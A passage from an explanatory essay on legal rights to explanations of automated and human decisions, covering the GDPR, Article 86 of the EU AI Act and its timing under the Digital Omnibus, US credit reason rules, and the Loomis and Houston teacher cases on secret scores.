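The ruling doesn't settle what happens if no short explanation exists, as in Hinton's example of 600,000 weak regularities. But the court refused to accept complexity as an excuse, which suggests that the firm would have to use another model if it couldn't explain even groups of facts, at least for decisions about people's credit.

The GDPR's right to learn about "the logic involved" is aimed at automated decisions, so it doesn't help an applicant when an officer reads her file himself and refuses her. She can still ask for her data and correct it, but the officer doesn't have to explain his reasoning unless another law requires it.

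### When the AI Act's right begins

Often a person makes the decision after seeing what an AI system recommends, and the EU's AI Act covers this case too. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, applies to decisions an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring and hiring. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

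The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the consumer organisation BEUC concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it doesn't apply where the GDPR's right does. BEUC also argues that "meaningful" should have the same sense as in CK's case, and that an explanation should help people notice breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight. It wants firms to give explanations without waiting for a request, though the article itself gives only a right to ask. These are a campaigning group's views on what official guidelines should say.

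It is hard to say when this right starts to apply. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, gives the original date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general starting date of August 2026 didn't change. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

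A bank could argue that the right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that no system would count as high-risk until December 2027 because the classification rules are postponed. An applicant could reply that lawmakers listed many postponed provisions and would have included Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. Both readings are possible, so until a court chooses between them, the applicant can't be sure of getting an explanation before that date.

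She also may not know there is anything to ask about. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved among the rules with a grace period.

The amended Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the postponed chapter takes effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs a network in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require one.

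### One rule for officers and networks

American credit law requires lenders to explain refusals whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't score enough points isn't enough. The reasons must come from what the scoring system scored or what the officer reviewed. The regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain, so a bank that can't identify the main reasons for a neural network's refusals can't lawfully use it to refuse people.

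The rule leaves the bank some choice about which reasons to report. Compared with applicants who only just passed, the woman who scored 85 fell furthest behind on her payment record, so this was the main reason for her rejection. The CFPB's official interpretation also allows lenders to compare her with all applicants. Suppose that they average 25 points for payment record, 45 for income and 20 for years in the job. With 18, 30 and 37 points, she is 7 short on payment record and 15 short on income, so income becomes the main reason. Either letter would be lawful, but the first might lead her to pay her bills on time and the second to look for a better-paid job.

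The same rule is also easier to enforce against a network, because an investigator with access can rerun the network to check a stated reason. The officer is therefore more likely to get away with giving an inaccurate reason, even though the law treats both equally on paper.

### Two secret scores

Courts in the United States have responded differently to scores calculated by secret methods. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin heard the case of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial program that Rudin criticised, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the program's maker treated the way it weighs its factors as a trade secret.

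The court upheld his sentence. It pointed out that he could check whether the answers and criminal record behind the score were correct, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the secrecy and about studies suggesting that the program might treat minority defendants unfairly.

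A year later, a federal judge in Houston was more sympathetic to a group of teachers. Their school district used SAS software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its code secret, so nobody outside the company could recalculate a score. The judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that the secrecy denied them due process, meaning a fair chance to contest the loss of their jobs. He suggested that the remedy might be to drop the policy and let SAS keep its code secret. The two sides settled before a final ruling, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

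The outcomes differ largely because the scores were used differently. In Loomis's case, a judge gave reasons in open court, and a higher court could review them. For a teacher facing dismissal over a low score, the score itself was the reason for the dismissal. This distinction resembles the approach in *Taxquet*, where an unexplained verdict could be fair if the surrounding proceedings made it understandable.

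But the safeguards for Loomis were weak. He could check his answers, but not whether the program gave one of them too much weight. A judge warned that scores may be unfair to some defendants still can't tell from the warning how much to adjust a particular score, or in which direction.

Neither case decided what courts should do about technical opacity. The companies could have ended the secrecy by publishing their methods, which would have let experts recalculate the scores. Recalculating a neural network's score would also show that the bank had run its model correctly, but not that the model was fair.

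### Firing people

California's law of September 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone regulates who makes the decision. A manager in California can still fire most workers without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful, such as race.

This is a clear double standard, though it has some justification. A manager usually knows things about a worker that no file contains, and he may hesitate to dismiss someone he has to face, whereas a program can dismiss 500 people in a minute. But requiring a person to take part helps only if that person really considers the case. A manager who approves 500 recommendations in a morning adds little more than a signature. The SCHUFA judgment offers a better test for such cases, because it is based on how heavily the decision depends on the score.

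### Reasons that people can contest

These rules don't consistently favour people over machines. The GDPR is stricter with automated decisions than with human ones because, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, automated processing poses particular risks to people's rights. American credit law applies the same standard to both. Judges have to give fuller reasons than COMPAS provided for its score, but a jury in Britain may give none.

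Europe's stricter rules for automated decisions are reasonable because a firm can repeat those decisions thousands of times, but they are less reasonable if they excuse loan officers from explaining their own. An applicant who is wrongly refused needs to know what to dispute, whether a person or a neural network made the decision, and American lenders have had to give reasons for human decisions for decades. Europe could remove much of the inconsistency by requiring more of loan officers, without relaxing its rules for neural networks.

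None of these laws gives the person affected a right to see every weight and calculation behind a decision. But the European Union's amendments let a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, order firms to give it access to certain AI systems and explain them. The amendments also let developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data won't do and strict conditions are met.

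In 2018 Hinton feared a rule that would require explanations of how AI systems work. The court's ruling in CK's case does require an explanation, but a counterfactual one may be enough.
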